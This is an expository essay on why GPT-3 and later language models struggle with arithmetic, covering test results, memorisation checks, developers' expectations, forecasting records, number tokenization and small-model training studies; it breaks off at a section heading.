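GPT-3 found multiplication harder than addition. The school method for 24 times 42 needs four single-digit products and then an addition, and GPT-3 had to give the result without writing down any of these steps. Later models have the same difficulty when they answer immediately. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested several, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. With its reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5 got 76.6% of additions right but only 14.2% of multiplications. With reasoning at the maximum, it got 98.4% of additions and 97.8% of multiplications right.

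The test with three single digits checks more directly whether GPT-3 could combine two steps. About 34% of its problems, such as 7−(2+3), have no multiplication and no negative result inside the brackets. Each of these takes two small additions or subtractions, and GPT-3 almost never got a single one of that size wrong when it was given examples. A model that could do one and then the other would score over 30% even if it failed every other problem in the test, but GPT-3 scored 21.3%.

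Some of the errors may come from the notation, because these questions use symbols, whereas the other tests spell out "plus" and "minus". But fifty solved problems in the same notation should have helped with that.

### Subtraction ahead of addition

GPT-3 was better at three-digit subtraction than three-digit addition, by 13 to 14 percentage points in all three prompting settings. Each test had 2,000 problems, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. With two-digit numbers, GPT-3 was better at addition, and with four and five digits its few-shot scores for the two operations were nearly equal. Brown and colleagues do not discuss the reversal.

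With random digits, 45% of additions need a carry in the units column, and the same share of subtractions need a borrow.

The length of the answer is a more promising explanation for the gap between addition and subtraction. Half of the sums in the three-digit test come to 1,000 or more, while no difference has more than three digits. If GPT-3 got the sums below 1,000 right as often as it got differences right, 94% of the time, it would have to get 67% of the larger sums right to score 80.4% overall. This explanation also fits the four-digit results, where accuracy fell sharply and the gap disappeared, since most problems of both kinds in that test contain four-digit numbers. It remains a guess because the published scores don't separate long answers from short ones.

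The same difference appeared in a later experiment. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reports that GPT-3, after fine-tuning on 1,000 plainly written problems, got 34% of additions and 84.8% of subtractions right. The advantage for subtraction is therefore not specific to OpenAI's prompts.

*Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tested eight openly available models that had only been pretrained, and found that they were much worse at subtraction than addition. Without examples, Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got almost every addition right but only about 57% of subtractions. Its subtraction accuracy was nearly perfect when the answer was positive and below 5% when it was negative. The models often produced the right digits but left out the minus sign. In three of them, the researchers could tell from the model's internal activity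 whether the answer should be negative, with at least 99% accuracy, so information about the sign was present but did not reach the output.

When given examples, GPT-3 cannot have omitted the minus sign often. A model that always omitted it would score at most about 50% on OpenAI's subtraction tests, and GPT-3 scored 94.2% on three digits. Without examples it scored 48.3%, so missing signs could account for a good part of its errors. Examples helped much less with the models that Jobanputra and colleagues tested, but instruction tuning fixed the problem, bringing nearly all of them above 90%.

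Comparisons like these need care because scores depend heavily on the test. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B, a pretrained Meta model with less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, got 100% on both simple addition and simple subtraction. In Jobanputra and colleagues' zero-shot tests, the Llama model of that size did poorly on both.

### The search for memorised sums

Since GPT-3's training text contained sums, Brown and colleagues checked whether it had memorised the answers. They searched the training text for the three-digit test problems, written like "123 + 456 =" or "123 plus 456", and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 answered about 1,600 of the additions correctly, so memorising those 17 could explain only about 1% of those correct answers.

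The search would miss a sum if its numbers were swapped or if it appeared in another layout, such as a worksheet column, a spreadsheet with totals, or a bill for two items. But there are a million possible three-digit additions, and memorising enough of them would take a great deal of such text. Even if other layouts were twenty times as common as the two the researchers searched for, they would cover only about 17% of the test.

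The researchers did not run this check on two-digit addition, where GPT-3 had a perfect score. There are only 10,000 such problems, so a training text of hundreds of billions of tokens could easily contain most of the answers in some form.

*Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) uses a single pair of sums to argue that GPT-3 relied on memory. GPT-3 correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999. When the researchers removed the last digit of the second number, it gave the same answer, although the right one is 21111110. They guess that GPT-3 had seen the first sum online. The wrong answer could also be a miscalculation, because lining up the numbers from the left instead of the right gives 99999998, one less than GPT-3's answer.

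Brown and colleagues also looked at GPT-3's wrong answers and found that it often failed to carry a 1. They took this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation rather than looking up a table. The mistake is evidence against GPT-3 having memorised whole sums, but weaker evidence against it having memorised a smaller table. A model that knew only the hundred sums of two single digits, and applied them column by column, would make the same mistake.

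A program that added every column correctly but never carried from one to the next would get 55% of two-digit sums right, 30% of three-digit sums, 17% of four-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums. GPT-3 got 100%, 80%, 26% and 9%. It must therefore have somehow carried correctly in most of the two- and three-digit sums that required it, but on five-digit sums it did no better than a program that never carries.

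The match at five digits doesn't prove that GPT-3 had stopped carrying. The 13-billion-parameter model's 55.5% on two-digit addition fits the same program just as well, but that model got 73.0% when its prompt held one example instead of fifty. Settling the question would require a count of errors by type, which Brown and colleagues did not give for the roughly 400 three-digit sums GPT-3 got wrong.

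## What the developers expected of GPT-3

Whether GPT-3's arithmetic was disappointing depends on what people expected. The expectation could be a recorded forecast, an extrapolation from the smooth fall in loss, or an assumption based on how well the model writes. OpenAI's researchers made predictions before they trained GPT-3, but no forecast for arithmetic has been found among them.

### What OpenAI bet on

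Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, gave the fullest account of those predictions in *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown* (2020). He described the project as a test of three ideas: that larger models would have a lower loss, that they would learn more from the text in their prompts, and that a lower loss would bring better scores on many practical tasks.

The first two ideas came from the scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues. The last came from GPT-2, which did several tasks it hadn't been trained for, but did them badly. Brown recalled that one of the methods it was compared with for summarising an article was to pick three of the article's sentences at random. But GPT-2's scores rose with size, and OpenAI took this as a hint that a much larger model would be useful.

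Brown had guessed that the loss had about a 60% chance of staying on its curve. The physicists on the team were more confident. The 60% estimate is Brown's only numerical prediction, and he reported it after the result was known.

The expectation that bears on arithmetic is that a lower loss brings better scores. OpenAI expected this on "many" tasks, but named none of them and gave no model size at which any ability should appear. It summarised the evidence with an average over 42 benchmarks, which Brown called a weird way to show it. (An earlier version had mixed translation scores with percentages.) Such an average can keep rising while some of the scores in it stay flat. Brown said that scores on most tasks, though not all, had improved as the loss fell. He didn't mention arithmetic, but he did single out a weakness in judging whether one sentence follows from another, and he did not know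 the reason for it.

Towards the end, Brown urged his listeners to spend two hours every couple of years writing down what they expected from AI and what would change their minds. He thought people rarely did this, and OpenAI seems to have rarely done it for individual abilities.

Dario Amodei came a little closer to expecting arithmetic. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he recalled why predicting text had seemed so promising to him in the years before GPT-3. By the time of the interview he was running Anthropic, an AI company that he, Brown and other former OpenAI staff had started in 2021. He explained that a document might contain the words "two plus two equals", and a model has to know the answer to predict what follows. He saw no obvious limit to how far this would go. This was a reason to expect that models would learn arithmetic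 eventually, but not a way to predict how large a model must be or how many digits it could handle.

Some of OpenAI's other expectations were specific and proved wrong. Sutskever told Clearer Thinking that before the company let outside developers use GPT-3, it expected propaganda to be a major use. It then looked for propaganda and had not found any by October 2022. Neither Sutskever nor Brown described arithmetic as another expectation that proved wrong.

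### A success, according to the paper

Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3's arithmetic favorably. Their abstract lists three-digit sums among the things the model does well, and their results section reports "strong proficiency" with small numbers and "reasonable proficiency at moderately complex arithmetic" overall. They note that two-digit multiplication takes an unusual amount of computation.

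The developers also used addition as an example in their introduction. People can switch between skills without effort, such as by adding two numbers in the middle of a long conversation, and the developers hoped that language systems would "someday" be as flexible.

The paper's limitations section would be the natural place to admit a disappointment. It says that GPT-3 repeats itself, contradicts itself and loses coherence over long passages. It also lists weaknesses in everyday physics, on the Words in Context and ANLI tests, and on some of the reading tests. The test failures surprised the authors, who call them "especially striking" because GPT-3 did so well elsewhere. The section does not list arithmetic as a weakness, even though GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten five-digit sums right.

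Researchers have reasons to present their results favourably, and a team that had privately hoped for perfect five-digit addition could have written the same sentences. But the paper does rule out the idea that OpenAI publicly set a standard for arithmetic and then missed it.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also says in its limitations section that simply enlarging models trained on prediction was likely to hit limits, and that other training methods would probably have to supplement this approach. Amodei told Patel that he had had similar doubts in 2020. GPT-3 seemed to him to have learned the essence of language already, so he wondered whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, would be a better use of computation than making models larger. Scaling then kept working for longer than he had expected.

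### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

The people who built GPT-3 later said they could not have forecast its arithmetic. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei said that loss falls smoothly but the ability to add appears suddenly. He said a model with 5 billion parameters always gets two- and three-digit sums wrong, while one with 100 billion gets 70 or 80% of them right. He was rounding, since smaller versions of GPT-3 did get a few sums right. A year later he told Patel that the loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures but that "specific abilities are actually very hard to predict". His first example was arithmetic, which emerged while he was working on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

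Ganguli and colleagues generalized this observation, arguing that a large model's loss is predictable but its abilities are not. They argue that a company can justify spending a great deal on a larger model because it can predict the loss, but cannot know beforehand exactly what the model will be able to do or what harm it might cause. Eight of the paper's 30 authors, including Brown and Amodei, had also co-written the GPT-3 paper.

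Their explanation is that any one task makes up a tiny part of everything a model predicts. Some invented numbers show how tiny. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.8. The loss on those tokens falls from 6.9 to 0.2, which is an enormous improvement. The change in the average loss is

$$\frac{6.9 - 0.2}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.000007$$

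Doubling a model's size lowers its average loss by about 0.1, some 15,000 times as much as learning to add would. You therefore couldn't tell from the loss curve whether a model had learned to add.

Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a single day. The comparison explains how a smooth average can coexist with sudden changes in its parts, but not why a particular ability should change suddenly, which they say is unclear. It is also imperfect, because a warm day is little help in predicting the weather on the same date next year, whereas if a model has learned to add, we can usually expect its larger successors to add too.

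Besides three-digit addition, they give two examples. One is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level, where guessing gets 25%. Versions of Gopher, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind, scored under 30% with fewer than 6 billion parameters and 60% with 280 billion. Those sizes differ nearly fifty-fold, so the score may have risen gradually between them. The other example is better evidence of an abrupt change. In a series of Google models that write short programs, the share of programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters, after improving very little over a hundredfold increase in size.

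These examples show that scores rose quickly, but not that nobody could have predicted the rise. Ganguli and colleagues don't report any forecast that failed. Amodei told Patel that long before a model gets a sum right, the probability it assigns to the right answer may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand. Somebody who had measured that probability might have predicted that the model would learn to add.

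One participant in the October 2020 workshop that Tamkin and colleagues summarise saw the growth of models' capabilities as predictable, saying it "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, so it is unclear whether this participant was from OpenAI. The remark was reasonable for average performance across many tasks.

The loss curve, then, promised nothing in particular about arithmetic, and GPT-3 could not fall short of it. A more natural yardstick is the trend in the smaller models' own scores, and GPT-3 did far better than that. Between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, a 54-fold increase, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. If it had kept growing at the same rate, the model with 175 billion parameters would have got about 3% of these sums right. It got 80%. (The projection is crude, because the smallest models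 got so few sums right.)

### Fluent prose and poor sums

GPT-3 could write a convincing 500-word news article, but it got only about a quarter of sums of two four-digit numbers right. A person who can write such an article can almost certainly do those sums with a pencil. GPT-3's arithmetic was very weak by that standard, and this is the sense of "fell short" that the developers' statements support best.

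Sutskever told Clearer Thinking that models like GPT-3 have an extraordinary vocabulary and can talk fairly well about almost any topic, but make mistakes that no human would make. People know far fewer topics, but know them much more deeply. He also said that GPT-3 as a whole could do many things "just not very well", which gave an early indication of what later systems might do. On maths, he said that GPT-3 does better if it writes out its reasoning step by step.

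Amodei said that this unevenness had contradicted his picture of intelligence. He described to Patel a familiar diagram that puts all minds on one scale, with the village idiot and Einstein very close together. If that diagram were right, a machine would pass through the human range quickly, and in every skill at about the same time. Amodei said that ten years earlier he would not have expected models like those of 2023, which could imitate a novelist's style in a sonnet but were only beginning to prove simple theorems. He added that models had real weaknesses in maths and programming until the 2023 generation.

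Amodei, one of GPT-3's developers, admitted surprise at a pattern that includes GPT-3's arithmetic. His remark doesn't show that a specific forecast about GPT-3 failed, because the expectation he described was general and he was recalling it after the pattern had become obvious.

Sutskever also gave a reason to doubt the opposite intuition, that a system that fails at something simple will never do it. He said that researchers who work with a system every day are so aware of its limitations that they have consistently underestimated what neural networks could become.

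### What outsiders made of the sums

The clearest complaint that arithmetic appeared only in large models came from outside OpenAI. An early critic of the GPT-3 paper had retrained all four sizes of GPT-2 on various collections of text and had seen them do roughly comparable tricks. This critic was most surprised by how large a model had to be before it could add from examples.

The critic also thought the test was badly designed. A model that has learned ordinary addition from its training text needs only an example or two to recognize the task, so it is unclear what a fiftieth solved sum could add. If the examples were instead teaching GPT-3 a rule, it would have a general ability to learn formal systems, which would be remarkable in a program trained on text. To test for that ability, the researchers should have used an invented operation that GPT-3 could not have read about.

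Others read the same scores as a breakthrough. One reader, who had tried several ways of getting GPT-2 to do basic sums without success, raised their estimate of the chance that existing methods would lead to superintelligence from below 30% to above 60% after seeing GPT-3's results. They also predicted that a model ten to a hundred times larger would almost certainly be able to use calculus. They argued that examples in a prompt leave the parameters unchanged, so any improvement from them must come from reasoning the model does while responding.

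That inference is hasty, because GPT-3 could solve most two-digit addition problems without any examples in the prompt, and examples can also help by showing the model which task to do. The critic's proposed experiment with an invented operation would have distinguished between these explanations, but none of OpenAI's ten arithmetic tests uses one. Later models did learn calculus, but their developers deliberately trained them in mathematics.

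Much of the disagreement came from people's different experiences with GPT-2. Those who had seen it do clever things expected models to learn addition sooner, while those who had seen it fail at addition were amazed that GPT-3 could add at all.

At least one outsider published predictions about GPT-3 more than a year before it appeared. The predictions were right that it would come out in 2020 and have between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, but wrong that it would generate pictures. They also included translation at 70% of human performance, but not arithmetic, which few people seem to have thought a text predictor might do.

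### Forecasts that were too low

By 2021 some researchers were collecting formal forecasts, and the largest errors were in the opposite direction. Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid professional forecasters, through a platform called Hypermind, to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions for which the system must supply its own answers.

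*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. The forecasters had given scores this high a very low probability on both benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

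Steinhardt had also been too cautious. In 2021 he was surprised that the forecasters expected a score as high as 52% on MATH by 2025, but systems came within two points of that in 2022. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, though he had no recorded predictions from them to check.

The platform limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may have made the misses look more extreme. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a separate group with a good record, for a forecast without that restriction. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

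The forecasters' miss on MATH depended heavily on one result. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, an article from a blog about the future of AI, points out that the 50% score came from a paper on Google's Minerva model that was published a day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was about 7%. If the contest had closed a week earlier, the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic.

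Minerva's score is also weaker evidence about the effect of size than it seems. The creators of MATH had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that, if the trend continued, real progress would need better methods as well as scale. As well as using scale, Google trained Minerva further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). So the forecasters underestimated how fast developers would improve at teaching mathematics to models, but the result is consistent with what the creators of MATH had said about size.

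Surveys of experts show a similar pattern over a longer period. In 2016, machine-learning researchers expected AI to be able to write simple sorting programs in Python by about 2026. Planned Obsolescence dates this to 2021. The same experts were too optimistic about robotics and games.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, and both results fell well inside his range, with MATH slightly below his median and MMLU somewhat above it. The Hypermind forecasters again set their MMLU prediction much too low. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt suggests that experts did better this time partly because they had worked out formal predictions with some money at stake, whereas the expert opinions he had heard a year earlier came from hallway conversations.

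## How number format and training text held arithmetic back

GPT-3's arithmetic was weak partly because of how numbers appeared in its input. Its tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, split numbers in ways that had little relation to hundreds, tens and units. Its training text also contained some numbers far more often than others.

### How common strings become tokens

GPT-3's tokens come from byte-pair encoding, originally a data compression method. It starts with single characters, finds the most common pair of neighbours in a sample of text, and makes that pair a new token. It then repeats the count with the new token included. For example, "t" and "h" might become "th", and "th" and "e" might then become "the". The merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a set size. Developers do this once, before they train the model.

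GPT-3's tokenizer gives single tokens to strings of digits that people write often. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found that nearly all three-digit multiples of ten have their own token, but they found no other clear pattern in which three-digit strings do. Every year from 1930 to 2020 also has its own token, according to *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023), presumably because people often write about recent years. The tokenizer splits most other four-digit numbers, and it can split consecutive numbers in different places. It cuts 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1.

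Those splits apply to a number standing alone. In a sentence, a number usually follows a space, which becomes part of the token and changes the splits. In *bpe blues +*, the blogger nostalgebraist counted the tokens for numbers with a leading space. Every one- and two-digit number is a single token. Of the three-digit numbers, 45% are one token and 55% are two. Almost 96% of four-digit numbers are two tokens, and the rest are one or three.

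### One sum in tokens

Take 362 + 123 = 485, with a space before each number:

| Number | Tokens | What the tokens stand for |
|---|---|---|
| 362 | 3, 62 | 3 hundreds and 62 units |
| 123 | 123 | 123 units |
| 485 | 48, 5 | 48 tens and 5 units |

To add 362 and 123, a child adds three pairs of digits without carrying. GPT-3 has to write "48" first, which requires the 3 from one token, the 6 inside "62", and the 1 and the 2 inside "123". To the model, a token is only an entry in a list. Nothing about the entry for "62" marks it as a 6 followed by a 2, so the model has to learn this from the training text. The same method doesn't transfer to 361 + 123, because 361 is a single token.

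Splitting numbers into tokens irregularly makes a general method of addition harder to learn, but doesn't rule it out. A model can learn which digits a token contains, as it learns other facts about tokens. Later OpenAI models, which have a token for every number of up to three digits, can add nine-digit numbers reliably if the tokens line up, and there are far too many such sums to memorise. *Integer tokenization is insane* therefore goes too far when it concludes that a model must solve almost all two-digit sums, and most three-digit ones, from memory.

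GPT-3's scores fit this account. It solved every problem in its two-digit addition test, where both numbers and the answer were always single tokens. It solved a quarter of the four-digit addition problems, where nearly every number is split into two or more tokens, at varying places. But longer sums also have more columns and appear less often in text, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much the tokens matter.

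### The same sums in different notations

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, isolated the effect by changing only how the numbers were written. They fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, on 1,000 additions, using a version with 220 million parameters. Then they repeated this for each notation:

| Notation | 832 becomes | Accuracy on addition |
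|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 832 | Zero from five digits upwards |
| Spaced digits | 8 3 2 | Much higher, but zero by 15 digits |
| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits |
| Digits with place values | 8 100 3 10 2 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

Spacing gives each digit its own token, but the model still has to count how many digits follow an 8 to know whether it means eight hundred or eight thousand. The last notation includes that place value. With enough training examples, every notation reached at least 97%, so the notation mainly affects how many examples a model needs. That matters for GPT-3, whose only examples were the sums that happened to be in its training text.

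*Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* (Akyürek and Akyürek, 2022) tested whether separating the digits would help Codex, a version of GPT-3 for programming. With three solved examples in the prompt, Codex could add numbers written normally, but it failed when commas or spaces separated the digits. T5 had been trained on each new notation, whereas Codex had only the examples in the prompt. A tidier format therefore seems to help only if the model has been trained on it.

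In *An amusing new twist on GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic*, a forum user asked GPT-3 to add "4 thousand 3 hundred 9 tens and 6" to 5,947 in the same style. It answered "10 thousand 3 hundred 13 tens and 13". It added the tens and units columns correctly, but the total is 100 too high because it counted the carry from the tens column twice. This is only one attempt, but it suggests that clearly labelled columns weren't enough for GPT-3 to get the sum right.

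### Cutting from the right

The strongest evidence from large models concerns GPT-3's successors, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI gave them a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and their tokenizer cuts longer numbers into threes from the left. Commas, which people place by counting from the right, force the cuts into different places. Singh and Strouse use this example:

| | First number | Second number | Sum |
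|---|---|---|---|
| Without commas | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| With commas | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

Without commas, the first token of the sum starts at the ten-millions place, while the first tokens of the two numbers being added start at the millions place. Commas line up each group of digits in the sum with the groups it depends on.

The researchers tested 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in each prompt. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. A dollar sign or hash in the same places worked about as well, so familiarity with commas doesn't explain the improvement. Separators that kept the left-to-right digit groups added just as many tokens and didn't help, so any extra room to compute from the added tokens doesn't explain it either.

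GPT-3.5's errors point to the same cause. In a larger set of problems without commas, it got about 94% right when the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers being added. When the sum was a digit longer, which misaligns the digit groups, it got 8.25% right. Nearly all of its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries made no difference. Errors this regular suggest that the model was more likely using a method that fails at a token boundary than vaguely recalling similar sums.

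GPT-3.5 could also insert the commas itself. When the examples showed it how to copy out the numbers with commas before adding, it did nearly as well as when the numbers already had commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped less.

The gap was smaller in GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse take this as a sign that larger models can partly overcome bad cuts. This assumes that Turbo is smaller than GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published either model's size. Singh and Strouse didn't test the original GPT-3. Its cuts were less regular than those of GPT-3.5, so misaligned groups would have been common even when all the numbers in a sum had the same length.

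### Writing the answer backwards

Giving each digit its own token doesn't solve every formatting problem. For example, 555 + 444 = 999, but 555 + 445 = 1000, so changing the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the answer. A language model has to write the first digit first, so it must work out all the carries before it writes anything. If it wrote the units first, each step would need only two digits and a carry.

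*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* tested the effect of digit order by training a model with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on three-digit additions, with one token per character. When the answers' digits were in the usual order, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 examples. When the digits were reversed, so that 128 + 367 gave 594, the model learned to add almost perfectly from about 2,500 examples.

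The reversed format makes addition easier, but a model may still not learn the digits from right to left, as in the school method. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports experiments in which small models with one token per digit learned the higher digits of a sum before the lower ones, whichever order they wrote them in.

### Why GPT-3 couldn't reverse a word

Tokens hide letters in the same way as digits. To recover a word from its reversed spelling, which GPT-3 almost never managed, a model has to know which letters are inside each token, as Brown and colleagues point out. A backwards word is also an unusual string, so the tokenizer breaks it up in places that need not match the pieces of the original. GPT-3 did best on the puzzle that put punctuation between the letters, which gives every letter its own token. (That puzzle also leaves the letters in order, which helps.)

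A later study, *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022), tested a newer version of GPT-3 on reversing words. The model got 46.4% right when the words were written normally and 75.8% when their letters were separated. The difference was larger in small models fine-tuned for the task. T5 reversed 49% of words made of tokens that appeared in its fine-tuning data, but only 0.25% of words with tokens that didn't. ByT5, a related model that reads text one byte at a time, reversed 99% of the words in both groups.

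Separating characters sometimes lowered GPT-3's accuracy, however. It fell from 84.2% to 56.2% on unit conversion and from 50.8% to 16.2% on unscrambling words. The researchers suggest that the unusual format made GPT-3's pretraining less useful, which would also explain why Codex failed with separated digits.

### Common numbers and rare ones

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found that a model's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher when multiplying by 24 than by 23. Format can't explain this gap, since each number is a single token.

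OpenAI has not released GPT-3's training text, so they mainly studied GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. They counted how often each whole number appears in the Pile. Then they gave GPT-J 5,000 additions and 5,000 multiplications. The first number was below 100 and among the 200 most frequent numbers, and the second ran from 1 to 50. They ranked the first numbers by frequency and compared the two ends:

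$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on the most frequent } 10\% - \text{accuracy on the least frequent } 10\%$$

They also ranked problems by how often the first number and the correct answer appear within five words of each other. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points:

| Task | Examples in prompt | Accuracy | Gap, by first number | Gap, by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
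| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 82.6 |

Even the rarer numbers in this test appear in the Pile on the order of millions of times. Converting years to months produced gaps of about 50 to 70 points whenever the prompt contained examples. But with at least eight examples, GPT-J converted decades to years almost perfectly, and the gap vanished. That task only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, which a model can easily learn as a general rule.

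Someone who knows how to multiply does about as well with 23 as with 24, so a large gap between frequent and rare numbers suggests that the model relies, at least in part, on what it remembers about particular numbers. The multiplication figure probably exaggerates this reliance, because frequent numbers tend to be small or round, and 2 × 17 is easier than 87 × 17 however often either appears in text. Many of the products are also long enough to split into several tokens. Addition is a cleaner comparison, because the numbers and their sums are all single tokens, and the gap there is much smaller. Razeghi and colleagues say they haven't shown that frequency causes the difference.

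OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text for its three-digit test sums and found hardly any. Razeghi and colleagues argue that such a search is not enough, because the frequency of a single number already predicts accuracy. Both findings can hold, since 24 × 37 may never appear in a model's training text even if 24 appears often, for example as the number of hours in a day or bottles in a crate. The search is evidence against GPT-3 having stored whole sums, while GPT-J's higher accuracy on frequent numbers is evidence against it having a procedure that works equally well on every number. GPT-3 may have had partial methods that worked better for frequent numbers, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this without its training text.

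Frequency doesn't limit every model this much. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* describes a small model whose training examples left out 500 of the three-digit numbers. When trained to write its answers in reverse, the model still got every tested sum involving those numbers right. It had seen only well-chosen additions, whereas GPT-J had to learn from whatever arithmetic appeared in its training text. Singh and Strouse found no strong frequency effect in GPT-3.5 either, but they could only estimate frequency roughly, from the order of the tokenizer's merges.

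### Number tokens after GPT-3

Most developers have since abandoned irregular number tokens. By May 2024, according to *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024), the main open models and GPT-4 used one of two regular schemes. One gives every digit its own token. The other has a token for every number of up to three digits and splits longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. Both were still in use in 2025 and 2026. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen models under the single-digit scheme, and OpenAI's latest open models and Meta's newer Llama models under the three-digit scheme. Many companies don't publish how their closed models handle numbers.

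Three-digit tokens take up less space and need fewer steps. Adding two nine-digit numbers takes nine or ten steps with single digits but only three or four with groups of three. However, the model has to learn sums for a million pairs of tokens instead of a hundred. Small models seem to do better with single digits. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained four-layer models on three-digit addition, using reversed numbers for the digit-by-digit versions. The best runs averaged 100% accuracy with a token per digit and 85% with a token per number.

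They argue that the output format matters more than the input format. A model that writes 578 as one token must get all three digits right in a single step, and if it fails, the training signal doesn't show which digit was wrong. To test this, they trained models that read numbers in one form and wrote them in the other. Models that wrote single digits learned quickly, and models that wrote whole numbers struggled, whichever form they read. But the best runs of both mixed types ended up at about 99%, so the evidence for their claim comes from how training went, not from the best final scores.

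Models are also harder to compare when they split numbers into tokens differently. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared such models without mentioning the difference, and only 11 reported how the models split numbers.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still lists tokenization and the uneven frequency of numbers in training text among four root causes of poor numeracy. Its example of poor tokenization, in which 12345 might be one token and 12346 two, fits GPT-3's scheme better than either of the newer schemes. Commas still affect some recent models. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), some models did as well or better with properly placed commas, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse whenever the numbers were formatted.

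### What a small model can learn from the right examples

A small model learned three-digit addition from examples with reversed answers, though it could do nothing else. GPT-3 has about 16,500 times as many parameters. About 2,000 training examples were enough for the small model to reach perfect accuracy when they also showed each column's sum and carry, and about 1,000 were enough when they explained every step in full.

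Accuracy in these experiments rose suddenly as the researchers added examples, with no change in the size of the model. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* offers a partial explanation. Put all the sums of two numbers below 100 in a square table. There are 10,000 entries, but each is just a row number plus a column number:

$$M_{ij} = i + j$$

Relatively few entries therefore determine all the others. A standard algorithm for filling in such tables began to succeed at about 1,500 known entries, and the small model began to add almost perfectly at about the same point. But the model must have been doing something different, because it could add numbers that were missing from its training, while the algorithm can't fill in a row with no known entries.

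Better training also improves multiplication. GPT-3 got 29% of two-digit multiplications right. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) changed how a 100-million-parameter model keeps track of each digit's position. After training on 300,000 examples, it could multiply numbers of up to 12 digits almost perfectly without writing any steps, whereas such a model fails at four digits with the usual training.

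Good examples don't necessarily teach a model a method that works for numbers of any length. The small addition model did poorly on sums of any length missing from its training data, even when the data included both shorter and longer ones. Nogueira and colleagues found that none of their models could add numbers longer than those in the training data, in any notation, even with 3 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues had slightly more success with a model that was trained on additions of up to 10 digits and could add 12-digit numbers.

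## How a model computes a sum, and why written steps help

GPT-3 has 96 layers, and it makes one pass through them for each token it writes. It uses about as much computation to choose the "of" in "a cup of tea" as to choose the first digits of a five-digit sum. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to the current position, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at that position.

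Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, suggest that language models struggle with long calculations partly because, unlike a person, a model that has to answer immediately can't spend longer on a harder sum.

### 478 + 256 in both directions

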